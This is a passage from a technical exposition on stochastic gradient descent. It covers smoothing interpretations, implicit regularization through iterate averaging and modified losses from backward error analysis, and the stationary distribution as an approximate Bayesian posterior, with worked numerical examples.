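A second account of SGD as smoothing does not involve the stationary distribution. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, look at the points y_k = θ_k − η∇L(θ_k), which a step along the full gradient would have reached. SGD never computes these points. It lands at θ_{k+1} = y_k − ηε, where ε is the noise, so the next such point is

y_{k+1} = y_k − ηε − η∇L(y_k − ηε).

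Averaging over ε gives E[y_{k+1}] = y_k − η∇g(y_k), where g(y) = E[L(y − ηε)]. The expected update of y is therefore a gradient step on g, a smoothed version of the loss L.

Smoothing can remove local minima. For example, L(θ) = ½θ² − 0.1 cos(10θ) is a parabola with ripples. Its lowest point is at 0, and it has two other local minima near ±0.57. Averaging over Gaussian displacements with standard deviation s multiplies the ripple by e^{−50s²} and leaves the shape of the parabola unchanged. At s = 0.13 the ripple is 43% of its original height, and both of the other minima are gone.

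Kleinberg and colleagues prove a convergence result for losses that become well behaved after smoothing. Its main condition is one-point strong convexity: for some target point p and some c > 0,

⟨∇g(y), y − p⟩ ≥ c‖y − p‖²

at all the points y that SGD can reach, so that a gradient step on g moves towards p. The original loss can have many local minima. The theorem also assumes that L has curvature at most M, that the noise is never longer than r, and that η is below 1/(2M), c/M² and 1/(2c). Then with probability at least ½, y comes within a squared distance of order ηr²/c of p and stays about that close, up to a logarithmic factor, for as many further steps as one specifies. The learning rate cannot be too small either, because for a given c the smoothing must be wide enough for the main condition to hold.

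The distance that the theorem guarantees can be too large to be useful. It is √(20b/a), with a = 2ηc − η²M² and b = η²r²(1 + ηM)², and the limits on η make it at least √20 · ηr · M/c. In the rippled example, M is 11 and the main condition requires ηr/c to be at least 0.15, so the bound is more than 7. Both false minima lie well within that distance, so the theorem does not show that SGD leaves them, although the constants in the bound were not optimised.

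Their simulation on a similar spiky function was more encouraging. They ran 100 trials from random starting points. Gradient descent without noise stopped at many different local minima. With too much noise, the iterates behaved like a random walk, but at an intermediate noise level every trial ended in a region around the lowest point, mostly between −1.5 and 1.5. Restarting there with less noise brought the iterates even closer to that point.

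They also tested the condition on ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers with about a million parameters each. In each run, they checked whether the negative gradient had a positive component along the direction from the current parameters to the parameters after 300 epochs. It did in nearly every epoch. The component was also positive on average over 100 random points within a distance of 0.5 of the current parameters, in every epoch they tested. A third kind of network, VGG, did not show the pattern. These results fit the theorem but do not test its main idea. The negative gradient already pointed towards the final parameters without smoothing, so the runs contain no example of a bad minimum that smoothing removed.

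The smoothed loss g differs from S because its displacements come from one step's noise and have variance η²σ², whereas the displacements in S accumulate over many steps and have variance of about ησ²/(2h). In the counting example at η = 0.1, these variances are 0.01 and 0.05, and the minimiser of g is about −0.005, while θ̄ is −0.026. The mean of y under the stationary distribution is also θ̄, because y differs from θ by a multiple of the gradient, whose average is zero. y follows the gradient of g only on average, and its fluctuations shift its mean past the minimiser of g.

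The two kinds of smoothing also depend on the batch size in different ways. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (Sato and Iiduka, 2023) calculates the width of the one-step smoothing as ητ/√B, where τ² bounds the variance of a single example's gradient. If the batch size doubles, the learning rate must therefore rise by a factor of √2 to keep this width the same, but by a factor of 2 to keep the stationary variance the same. Sato and Iiduka conclude that lowering the learning rate during training amounts to graduated optimization, a method that first minimises a heavily smoothed function and then reduces the smoothing in stages.

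Their analysis assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every step. Kleinberg and colleagues let it depend on θ_k, so g changes from step to step and there may be no single function on which SGD descends. Sato and Iiduka also cover noise with infinite variance. The growth of the loss then matters, because the average that defines the smoothed loss must be finite. For a quadratic loss, this average is infinite everywhere.

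### Doubts about the regularized reading

In ridge regression, the statistician writes down the penalty before fitting the model. The smoothed loss S depends on the distribution of ζ, and so on the learning rate, the batch size, the noise and the loss itself. In general one therefore has to run SGD to find out which function its mean minimises. For small η, however, the covariance Σ follows from H and C at θ\*, so one can calculate the penalty without running SGD, as in the counting example. This gives the testable prediction that doubling η or halving B doubles the penalty and, to leading order, the shift. The calculation requires θ\* itself, so it explains where the mean lies but does not reduce the computation needed to find it.

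One way around the difficulty is to choose the smoothing oneself. Damian and colleagues do this for single-index models, where the output depends on a d-dimensional input only through its component along one unknown direction. They run SGD on a loss averaged over random rotations of the current guess, at an angle set in advance. How hard the direction is to learn depends on a whole number k that measures how flat the loss is near a random guess. When k is at least 3, online SGD needs about d^(k−1) examples on the original loss but only about d^(k/2) on the smoothed loss, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about 30,000 examples instead of a million. The averaging brings out a signal that the noise in a single example's gradient would otherwise hide. The algorithm turns the smoothing off once the guess is close to the right direction, so here the smoothing helps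 SGD find the solution but does not define it.

Finding a penalty also does not explain why a model predicts well on new data. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) constructs examples of SGD on convex losses where no distribution-independent regularizer can account for its performance. This result does not apply to the curvature penalty, which depends on the data through Σ. Another example in the paper rules out a broad class of distribution-dependent regularizers, including all strongly convex ones. The curvature penalty is usually not strongly convex, and for the yes-or-no model above it is not convex. Even so, that model's mean moves to a more confident prediction, and the derivation does not imply that this improves accuracy.

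For a quadratic loss, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the penalty ½ tr(ΣH) is constant and leaves θ̄ at θ\*. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) show in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* that the noise is harmful in least squares. They model SGD as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, plus random noise with mean zero. Because the gradient is linear, the average over runs follows gradient flow exactly. If the loss on new data is convex, its average over the noisy runs is therefore at least the loss of gradient flow. They prove that with many parameters, the training and test losses of SGD with single-example batches closely match those of this noisy process, so SGD overfits when gradient flow does.

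The mean of the iterates may still be a good estimate. The harm that Paquette and colleagues describe is the gap between the average loss of the iterates and the loss at their mean, and averaging the iterates removes this gap. They also state that their results leave open whether noise helps in non-convex problems, where the curvature varies and the penalty can have an effect.

The penalty also disappears if the model fits every training example exactly. All the individual gradients are then zero at θ\*, so the noise covariance Σ is zero at that point and a run that reaches θ\* stays there. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) gives the example of a one-parameter regression in which every output is zero. With a small learning rate, SGD converges to zero with probability one, whereas a model of SGD with constant noise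 covariance predicts permanent fluctuations. A penalty calculated from that model would therefore be wrong.

### Averages that reproduce ridge regression

With a quadratic loss, the mean can still be regularized if the average includes the early part of the run. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, give the iterates geometrically decaying weights, so that the first iterates count most. The expected weighted average is exactly the ridge solution.

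The derivation takes a few lines. Let L be quadratic with Hessian H and minimiser θ\*, and start SGD at θ_0 = 0. The average over runs after k steps is

E[θ_k] = (I − (I − ηH)^k)θ\*.

Give θ_k the weight (1 − β)β^k for some β between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1 over an infinite run, and summing the geometric series gives

Σ (1 − β)β^k E[θ_k] = θ\* − (1 − β)(I − β(I − ηH))⁻¹θ\* = βηH((1 − β)I + βηH)⁻¹θ\*.

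Dividing numerator and denominator by βη turns this into

H(H + λI)⁻¹θ\*, with λ = (1 − β)/(βη),

which is the minimiser of L(θ) + ½λ‖θ‖². The printed version in Neu and Rosasco has an extra factor of β, because their formula for the expected iterate counts one step too many.

With η = 0.1 and β = 0.99, λ is 0.01/0.099, or about 0.101. A direction with curvature 1 keeps 1/1.101 ≈ 91% of θ\*, and one with curvature 0.01 keeps 0.01/0.111 ≈ 9%. After 1,000 steps the remaining weights sum to less than 0.0001, so a finite run is enough.

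One can also read the weights as probabilities. If SGD stops at each step with probability 1 − β, it stops at step k with probability (1 − β)β^k, and the weighted average is the expected iterate at which it stops. The mean stopping step is β/(1 − β), which is 99 for β = 0.99, and λ is 1 divided by the product of η and this mean. Statisticians had long known that early stopping resembles ridge regression. Neu and Rosasco show that a geometrically distributed stopping time makes the match exact.

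The weighted average matches the ridge solution only in expectation. Ridge regression reduces variance as λ grows, but a large λ in the averaging scheme puts most of the weight on a few early iterates, whose noise does not cancel. In the worked example, with noise of variance 1, the weighted average has a standard deviation of 0.06 in the steep direction and 0.64 in the flat one. If θ\* is 1 in both directions, the flat coefficient is 0.09 ± 0.64. A longer run does not reduce this noise, because later iterates have almost no weight. Neu and Rosasco prove that the weighted average still achieves the best possible error rates, despite the additional variance, if λ is of order 1/(ηn) for n examples.

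Tail averaging, which averages only the last iterates of a run, works better than geometric averaging for long runs, but geometric averaging works better when there is little data or the curvature is very uneven. Geometric averaging also makes it easier to tune λ, because one can store the iterates of a single run and reweight them with different values of β instead of running regularized SGD again for every λ. *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging* (2020) extends the idea to changing learning rates, to accelerated and preconditioned forms of SGD, and to general smooth, strongly convex losses.

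Ali and colleagues compare ridge regression with SGD that is stopped early, without averaging. They model SGD as stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time process whose drift and noise match the mean and covariance of an SGD step. They start the process from zero and compare it at time t = ηk with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. In a direction with curvature h, the average over runs has covered a fraction 1 − e^{−ht} of the way to θ\*, and ridge regression covers ht/(1 + ht). At t = 10 these fractions are 99.995% and 91% for h = 1, and 9.5% and 9.1% for h = 0.01. The fraction for gradient flow is never more than 1.3 times the fraction for ridge regression.

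From this they show that the expected squared error of the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, plus a term proportional to η/B from the noise of the batches. The bound holds at every time t and for any input data, provided the learning rate is small enough. In a simulation with 100 observations, 500 parameters and batches of 20, the error of SGD was at most 1.72 times that of ridge regression along the whole path. When they chose the best stopping time and the best λ by balancing bias against variance, the error of stochastic gradient flow was 1.0032 times that of ridge regression.

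Both results concern the path from the starting point, not the stationary mean. Neu and Rosasco's weighted average is pulled towards zero because the run starts there. If θ_0 is another point, the weighted average minimises L(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ_0‖² in expectation. If θ_0 is drawn from the stationary distribution, the average has expectation θ\* and there is no shrinkage. In the comparison with stochastic gradient flow, λ = 1/t falls to zero as the run goes on.

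The path can also differ from ridge regression more than these results suggest, sometimes to its advantage. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for every linear regression problem in the class it studies, gradient descent stopped at a time proportional to 1/λ has an excess loss on new data of at most a constant times that of ridge regression. On some problems it is smaller by a power of the sample size, even when ridge regression uses the best λ. The steep direction above shows why, since the path there is within 0.005% of θ\* while ridge regression is still 9% short. For SGD that uses each example once, with a learning rate that decays from η in stages, the paper identifies 1/(ηN) as the effective strength of regularization, where N is the number of examples divided by its logarithm. This form of SGD does better than ridge regression on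 some problems and worse on others, and the same is true when it is compared with gradient descent.

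## The mean path over an epoch and its modified loss

A run of SGD may stop long before it becomes stationary, so the average position over runs during training also matters. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate this average after one epoch in which SGD uses each example once. At small learning rates, it lies close to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss, which is the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. Their derivation adapts backward error analysis, a method from numerical analysis for describing the error of step-by-step calculations.

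### Backward error analysis of gradient descent

Gradient descent approximates gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), with straight steps of duration η. For L(θ) = ½θ² and η = 0.1, one step multiplies θ by 0.9, while the flow multiplies it by e^{−0.1}, or about 0.905. The usual analysis measures this gap. In backward error analysis, we instead look for a different flow that passes through the points gradient descent reaches. For this loss, that flow is gradient flow on a slightly steeper parabola, with curvature −ln(0.9)/0.1 ≈ 1.054.

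For a general loss, one finds the new flow by comparing Taylor expansions. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied the method to gradient descent, and *Learning the identity* (2026) gives a short version of the derivation. Along the gradient flow, the second time derivative of θ is ∇²L∇L, so after time η

θ(η) = θ − η∇L + (η²/2)∇²L∇L + O(η³).

A gradient descent step ends at θ − η∇L, without the η² term. Now let the flow run on L + ηR for some function R. This adds −η²∇R to the expansion, and the two η² terms cancel if

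∇R = ½∇²L∇L = ∇(¼‖∇L‖²).

Full-batch gradient descent therefore follows the flow of

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

with an error of order η³ per step, compared with η² for the flow of L. For the parabola, the modified loss has curvature 1.05, and its flow multiplies θ by 0.9003 in one step.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimiser of L is also a minimiser of the modified loss. But if there are many minimisers, the penalty can change which one the path reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with the loss ½(y − abx)², where a and b are parameters and x and y are fixed numbers. Its minimisers form the curve ab = y/x. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but a gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²x²(y − abx)². With larger steps, a and b end up closer in size, so the path reaches a point on the curve nearer the origin. The flow of the modified loss shrinks a²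 − b² at the same rate, to leading order.

Barrett and Dherin also trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Networks trained with larger learning rates reached higher test accuracy and had smaller gradients at the point where it peaked. Because learning rates affect training in many ways, they ran a control that added the penalty explicitly to the loss of a ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. This raised test accuracy by more than 12%. They also describe the implicit penalty as stronger in larger networks, but this depends on their defining it as the mean squared gradient entry multiplied by η/4 times the number of parameters. The product is (η/4)‖∇L‖² for a network of any size.

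### One epoch without replacement

Suppose the N examples form m = N/B batches, and let L_k be the average loss on batch k, so that L is the average of the L_k. SGD takes one step on each batch. After the first step, θ has moved by −η times a batch gradient, which changes the gradient that SGD finds on the next batch. Adding up these effects over an epoch gives

θ_m = θ_0 − mη∇L + η² Σ_j Σ_{k before j} ∇²L_j∇L_k + O(m³η³),

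with all derivatives at θ_0. To first order in η, the epoch is a single full-batch step with learning rate mη. The batch errors add up to zero because SGD has used every example exactly once. The order of the batches affects only the η² term.

Now average over all orders. Batch k comes before batch j in half of them, so the double sum becomes

½ Σ_{j≠k} ∇²L_j∇L_k = ½m²∇²L∇L − ½ Σ_k ∇²L_k∇L_k.

The gradient flow of L over time mη produces the first term on the right by itself. The second term equals −¼ Σ_k ∇‖∇L_k‖², and a penalty must account for it. The mean of θ_m therefore follows the flow of

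L(θ) + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖∇L_k(θ)‖²,

with an error of order m³η³ over the epoch. Since the batch errors ∇L_k − ∇L sum to zero, the penalty splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

The full-gradient part is the same penalty that appears in the modified loss of full-batch gradient descent. The noise part is large where the gradient varies a lot between batches. Its average over random ways of dividing the data into batches is (η/4) tr C, which for a large dataset is proportional to η/B. If the noise part dominates, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the penalty nearly unchanged.

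The noise part exists because SGD samples without replacement. Once a batch has been used, the gradient errors of the remaining batches average to a small error in the opposite direction, so successive steps are correlated. If SGD draws its batches independently, the expected value of ∇²L_j∇L_k for two different steps is ∇²L∇L. The same calculation then gives L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², which is also the modified loss without noise.

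### When the derivation holds

The derivation neglects terms of order m³η³, so the product of mη and the curvature has to be small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation, because datasets usually contain many batches. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) lists values of mη for common training recipes of the time. They range from 9.4 to 190 for a simple network on MNIST and from 4.7 to 470 for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million photographs. Only a recipe with batches of 4,096 images has a value below 1.

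Beneventano's analysis requires mη to be small only relative to the gradient. The weight of the penalty on the gradient covariance then depends on the curvature h. In flat directions it is the weight that Smith and colleagues found, but in steep directions it falls roughly as 1/(mηh). The penalty therefore acts mainly in flat directions, and in steep ones SGD without replacement behaves much like SGD with replacement.

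The result also concerns only the average over batch orders. In the counting example, with loss e^θ − xθ, let the data be the counts 0 and 2, with B = 1. Starting at the minimiser θ = 0 with η = 0.1, an epoch ends at +0.0095 if SGD uses 0 first and at −0.0105 if it uses 2 first. The average displacement is −0.0005, about a twentieth of the displacement in either run. Smith and colleagues note an exception. If a second epoch uses the same batches in reverse order, the effects of order cancel over the two epochs, and the individual run follows the modified flow as accurately as the mean does.

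### Comparison with the stationary penalty

For SGD with replacement, the stationary penalty ½ tr(Σ∇²L), with Σ held fixed, equals (η/4) tr C at the minimiser, the same number as the noise part of the epoch penalty. But the two are different functions of θ and can push in different directions. The slope of the stationary penalty depends on how the curvature changes with θ, and the slope of the epoch penalty on how the noise changes. In one dimension, with curvature h, third derivative t, noise variance C and slope C′ of the noise variance at θ\*, the means shift by

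−ηtC/(4h²) with replacement, and −ηC′/(4h) without replacement.

The second formula requires mηh to be small and describes the iterates at the ends of epochs.

In the counting example, L = e^θ − θ and the noise variance is 1 everywhere, so the noise part of the epoch penalty is the constant η/4 and does not move the minimiser. The full-gradient part is zero at θ\* = 0. For the dataset of 0 and 2 at η = 0.1, the mean at the ends of epochs settles at about −0.003, roughly a tenth of the −η/4 shift under sampling with replacement. The remaining shift is of order η².

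*Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2015) gives an example of the opposite case, with two component losses, ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)² + ½θ², whose average is ¾θ² plus a constant. Since the average loss is quadratic, the stationary mean under sampling with replacement is exactly the minimiser, 0. But the components have different curvatures, so the noise variance, (1 + θ/2)², changes with θ, and reshuffling shifts the mean to about −η/6.

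| Average loss | Noise variance | Shift with replacement | Shift without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^θ − θ | 1 | −η/4 | 0 |
| ¾θ² | (1 + θ/2)² | 0 | −η/6 |

The shifts in the table are to first order in η, and those in the last column assume that mη is small.

When batches are sampled with replacement, the shift comes from a spread that takes many steps to build up. This spread is small over a single short epoch, which is why it does not appear in the analysis of Smith and colleagues. Without replacement, the errors nearly cancel by the end of each epoch, so the spread never builds up. This cancellation fails if the epoch is long. In the counting example with 1,000 batches and η = 0.1, most of the batches have little effect on the parameter by the end of the epoch, and the shift is again close to −η/4.

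Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues thus found the displacement caused by reshuffling before Smith and colleagues described it as a penalty. The earlier paper treated it as a bias and proposed estimating it during the run and subtracting it. Emmanouilidis and colleagues also treat it as a bias. They prove that reshuffling reduces the mean squared error from order η to order η² but leaves a bias proportional to η, which they remove by combining runs at η and 2η. They state that the remaining bias is of order η³, but in the quadratic example it is of order η². The mean there is exactly −η/(6 − 4η), so the combination leaves an error of about 2η²/9. The Gaussian noise they add to the gradients does not change this error, because the noise has mean zero and the updates are linear.

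### Adding the penalty to the loss

Smith and colleagues tested whether the penalty can account for the benefit of large learning rates by adding it to the loss with a coefficient of their choice:

L(θ) + (λ/4m) Σ_k ‖∇L_k(θ)‖².

If the theory is right, training with a small η and λ = η′ should give results similar to ordinary training with the larger learning rate η′. In their main experiment, they trained a small Wide-ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs, with batches of 32, a constant learning rate, and no momentum or batch normalization. They ran each setting seven times and averaged the best five runs, using each run's highest test accuracy during training. This selection makes the reported accuracies somewhat optimistic.

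With the original loss, test accuracy was highest at η = 2⁻⁶. With the explicit penalty and the learning rate fixed at 2⁻⁹, it was highest at λ = 2⁻⁶, as the theory predicts. The penalty also removed most of the advantage of large learning rates. Without it, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy, but with λ = 2⁻⁶, both were 2⁻⁸. Different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy if η/B was the same or, with the explicit penalty, if λ/B was the same, although Smith and colleagues could not test very large batches.

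These experiments lie outside the range of the derivation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so m is about 1,560, and mη is about 24 at the best learning rate and 3 at the small one. At the best learning rate, the approximation can hold only in directions where the curvature is well below 1/24. The match between λ and η is evidence that the penalty remains useful at such learning rates, but the theory does not guarantee it.

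On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the match was weaker for a network with three wide layers. The best λ was 2⁻², eight times the best learning rate of 2⁻⁵. But λ = 2⁻⁴ gave nearly the same accuracy as training with the best learning rate.

Smith and colleagues also compared their account with the view that SGD generalizes well because its path fluctuates randomly. They took n consecutive steps on each batch, each with learning rate η/n. To first order in η, this has the same mean and noise as one step of size η, but the epoch penalty is n times smaller. With a larger Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for n = 1 to 88.8% for n = 16, even though training with n = 16 took 16 times as many gradient steps. On Fashion-MNIST, test accuracy depended on the size of the individual steps, η/n, and hardly on η. Both results favour the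 penalty over a model that includes only first-order effects of η. They do not exclude other effects of large steps, such as oscillation along steep directions, which Smith and colleagues leave as an open question.

The explicit penalty requires a lot of computation because its gradient involves second derivatives. Smith and colleagues report that it typically multiplies the computation needed for training by 5 to 10. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes two ways to compute the penalty's gradient: differentiating through the gradient calculation, or comparing gradients of the loss at two nearby points.

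### Momentum, several steps and later work

Many practitioners add heavy-ball momentum to SGD, so that each update includes β times the previous one, for some β between 0 and 1. Under a constant gradient, the steps approach η/(1 − β) times the gradient, so η/(1 − β) is called the effective learning rate. *Implicit Regularization in Heavy-Ball Momentum Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to this case. For full batches, the penalty on ‖∇L‖² is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as strong as without momentum at the same effective learning rate, which is a factor of 19 for β = 0.9.

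For minibatches, they conclude that momentum strengthens the penalty by a factor of about 1/(1 − β) at equal effective learning rates. But in their formula momentum also multiplies the loss by this factor. Relative to the loss, the full-gradient part of the penalty is again (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as strong as without momentum, and the noise part is no stronger. Momentum should therefore matter less when batches are small and the noise part dominates.

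They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with large batches of 640 images, keeping the effective learning rate at 0.1. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached a test accuracy of 78.7% with β = 0.3 and 82.4% with β = 0.8. The accuracy at β = 0.3 had a standard deviation of 9.3 points, so part of the difference may come from unstable training rather than the penalty. The largest β gave the best result in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset.

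The average over batch orders does not show what happens in a particular run. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, derive a modified loss for n steps on known batches in a known order. It contains a penalty on the gradient of their average loss, and a term that decreases as the inner product between each batch's gradient and the earlier batches' gradients at the starting point increases. SGD can increase this inner product by moving to where the batch gradients are better aligned, or by making the gradients longer, though the penalty counteracts the lengthening. Averaging their modified flow over all orders recovers the flow of Smith and colleagues. The modified loss depends on the starting point, so it describes only those n steps, and nη must still be small.

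*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) connects the noise part of the penalty to the gap between training and test loss. It bounds the expected gap by a quantity that includes the trace of the gradient covariance, which the penalty reduces. It also states that SGD with replacement has a noise penalty, but this does not hold for the mean path. A single step on batch k follows the flow of L_k + (η/4)‖∇L_k‖², and the average of these modified losses contains the noise part. However, the flow of L_k over the step also has a second-order term, (η²/2)∇²L_k∇L_k, whose average cancels the effect of the penalty.

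*Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the analysis to networks whose predictions for one data point depend on that point's neighbours, so the examples are not independent. The derivation still works because it requires only that the loss is a sum and that training uses gradient steps.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, propose a way to measure such penalties in real training runs. They take the part of each parameter update that the loss gradient does not explain, fit it with the gradient of a candidate penalty, and estimate the penalty's strength. They apply this method to Barrett and Dherin's penalty, among other applications. In full-batch gradient descent, each update is exactly −η∇L and leaves no remainder to fit, so a test of this kind has to compare the steps with a continuous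 path.

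## The stationary distribution as an approximate Bayesian posterior

The preceding sections evaluate the mean of SGD's stationary distribution, but the spread around the mean can also be useful. In Bayesian statistics, the answer to a fitting problem is a posterior distribution over the parameters, and its width measures how uncertain they remain given the data. Mandt and colleagues show how to tune SGD with a constant learning rate so that its stationary distribution approximates the posterior, which lets the iterates serve as approximate posterior samples.

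### The posterior and its mode

A Bayesian model has two parts. The prior p(θ) describes which parameters are plausible before seeing any data, and the likelihood p(x_n | θ) is the probability of example n given θ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihoods of all N examples. If the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N)(Σ ln p(x_n | θ) + ln p(θ)),

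then the posterior density is proportional to e^{−N L(θ)}, and the minimiser θ\* is its highest point, the posterior mode.

The regularization comes from the prior. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ² for each parameter adds the ridge penalty ‖θ‖²/(2Nτ²) to the loss.

Near θ\*, the loss is approximately quadratic with Hessian H, so the posterior is approximately Gaussian with mean θ\* and covariance (NH)⁻¹. It is wide in flat directions and narrows as the dataset grows.

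### From SGD to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process

Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions about SGD:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian. The batch gradient is an average over B examples, so the central limit theorem supports this for large batches.
- The noise covariance C is the same wherever the iterates go.
- The learning rate is small enough for a continuous-time process to replace the separate steps.
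- The iterates stay where the loss is close to a quadratic with positive curvature in every direction.

With these assumptions, one step is

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − ηH(θ_k − θ\*) − ηC^{1/2}z_k,

where z_k is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and C^{1/2} is the matrix whose square is C. Now let each step take a time η. The second term is a steady pull of strength H(θ − θ\*) acting for a time η. Brownian motion W moves by √η·z in that time, so the noise is √η·C^{1/2} times a Brownian increment. In continuous time, this becomes the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

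dθ = −H(θ − θ\*)dt + √η C^{1/2}dW.

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. It describes a particle on a spring that random collisions push about, and its stationary distribution is a Gaussian with mean θ\*. In a short time dt, the spring changes the covariance by −(HΣ + ΣH)dt and the noise adds ηC dt. The two cancel when

HΣ + ΣH = ηC.

This is the small-η equation from the theory of bias. For one parameter with ηh = 0.1, it gives a variance 5% below the exact value.

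When η is small, the stationary distribution can be approximately Gaussian even if the gradient noise is not. In *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021) prove that (θ − θ\*)/√η tends to a Gaussian with this covariance as η goes to zero, for smooth, strongly convex losses and independent noise of any distribution with finite variance. The proof assumes a uniqueness condition, which they verify in one dimension. The limit is different if the curvature at the minimum is zero. For L = θ⁴/4, a typical distance from the minimum is of order η^{1/4}, and the limiting distribution is not Gaussian.

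### The best learning rate

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they coincide. From the Gaussian of SGD to that of the posterior, with D parameters, it is

KL = ½(N tr(HΣ) − ln|NH| − ln|Σ| − D),

where |·| is the determinant. Taking the trace of HΣ + ΣH = ηC gives tr(HΣ) = ½η tr C. Since Σ is proportional to η, ln|Σ| is D ln η plus a constant. So

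KL = ¼ηN tr C − ½D ln η + constant,

which is smallest at

η\* = 2D/(N tr C).

C is inversely proportional to the batch size B, so the best learning rate η\* is proportional to B, and the stationary distribution depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B. Suppose SGD estimates the mean of 10,000 numbers with variance 1, using batches of 100. Then C = 0.01 and η\* = 0.02. At this learning rate, the iterates have a standard deviation of 0.01, which is also the posterior standard deviation for a Gaussian model with variance 1 and a flat prior.

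With several parameters, the learning rate scales Σ but cannot change its shape. In linear regression with a correct model, C = H/B and Σ = (η/(2B))I, so the stationary distribution is equally wide in every direction, while the posterior is wider in flatter directions. For N = 1,000 and two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, the stationary distribution at the best learning rate is 1.4 times too wide in the steep direction and 7 times too narrow in the flat one.

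Replacing the learning rate with a matrix, called a preconditioner, removes this mismatch. The best choice is (2/N)C⁻¹, for which Σ is exactly (NH)⁻¹. In the linear regression, it makes the influence of the starting point shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2B/N, per step in every direction. But a full matrix has D² entries, far too many for a neural network. The best diagonal preconditioner divides the gradient for each parameter by that parameter's noise variance.

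### Why the mean moves with the posterior

The quadratic assumption puts the SGD mean and the posterior mean at θ\*. For other losses both move, and the Bayesian reading then gives the displacement of θ̄ a new meaning. The gradient of the posterior density is −N∇L times the density. Its integral is zero if the density vanishes at infinity, so the average of ∇L over the posterior is zero. The stationary distribution of SGD satisfies the same condition. The expansion that gave the bias of θ̄ therefore also applies to the posterior, whose mean differs from its mode by about

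−½H⁻¹∇³L(θ\*)[(NH)⁻¹].

If the stationary distribution of SGD has the same covariance as the posterior, their means are displaced from the mode by the same amount to leading order. In the counting example, with N counts averaging 1 and a flat prior on θ, the posterior mean is about −1/(2N). The best learning rate, η = 2B/N, shifts the SGD mean by −η/(4B), which is also −1/(2N). For N = 100, the shift is −0.005, against a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. The shift is therefore a bias when estimating the mode but, to leading order, correct when estimating the posterior mean.

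### Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, samples from the posterior by adding noise of its own:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η(∇L(θ_k) + ε_{k+1}) + √(2η/N) z_k.

With a constant learning rate, its covariance satisfies

HΣ + ΣH = ηC + (2/N)I.

Mandt and colleagues give the gradient-noise term a different coefficient, which does not follow from their update rule. If η is very small, the first term on the right is negligible, Σ is (NH)⁻¹, and no preconditioner is needed. At larger η, the gradient noise makes the distribution too wide. With one parameter and η = η\*, the two kinds of noise contribute equally to the variance, which is twice that of the posterior. Langevin dynamics therefore needs learning rates well below η\*, where the iterates take longer to explore the posterior.

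### Experiments on small regressions

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three datasets: 4,898 wines with 11 features, 45,730 protein structures with 8, and 245,057 samples of skin colour with 3. They used linear regression for the first two and logistic regression for the third. The measured covariance of the iterates agreed well with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck prediction. The table gives the KL divergence from each method's samples to the posterior, using Gaussian approximations for both. Black-box variational inference fits an approximate posterior directly by gradient steps.

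| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

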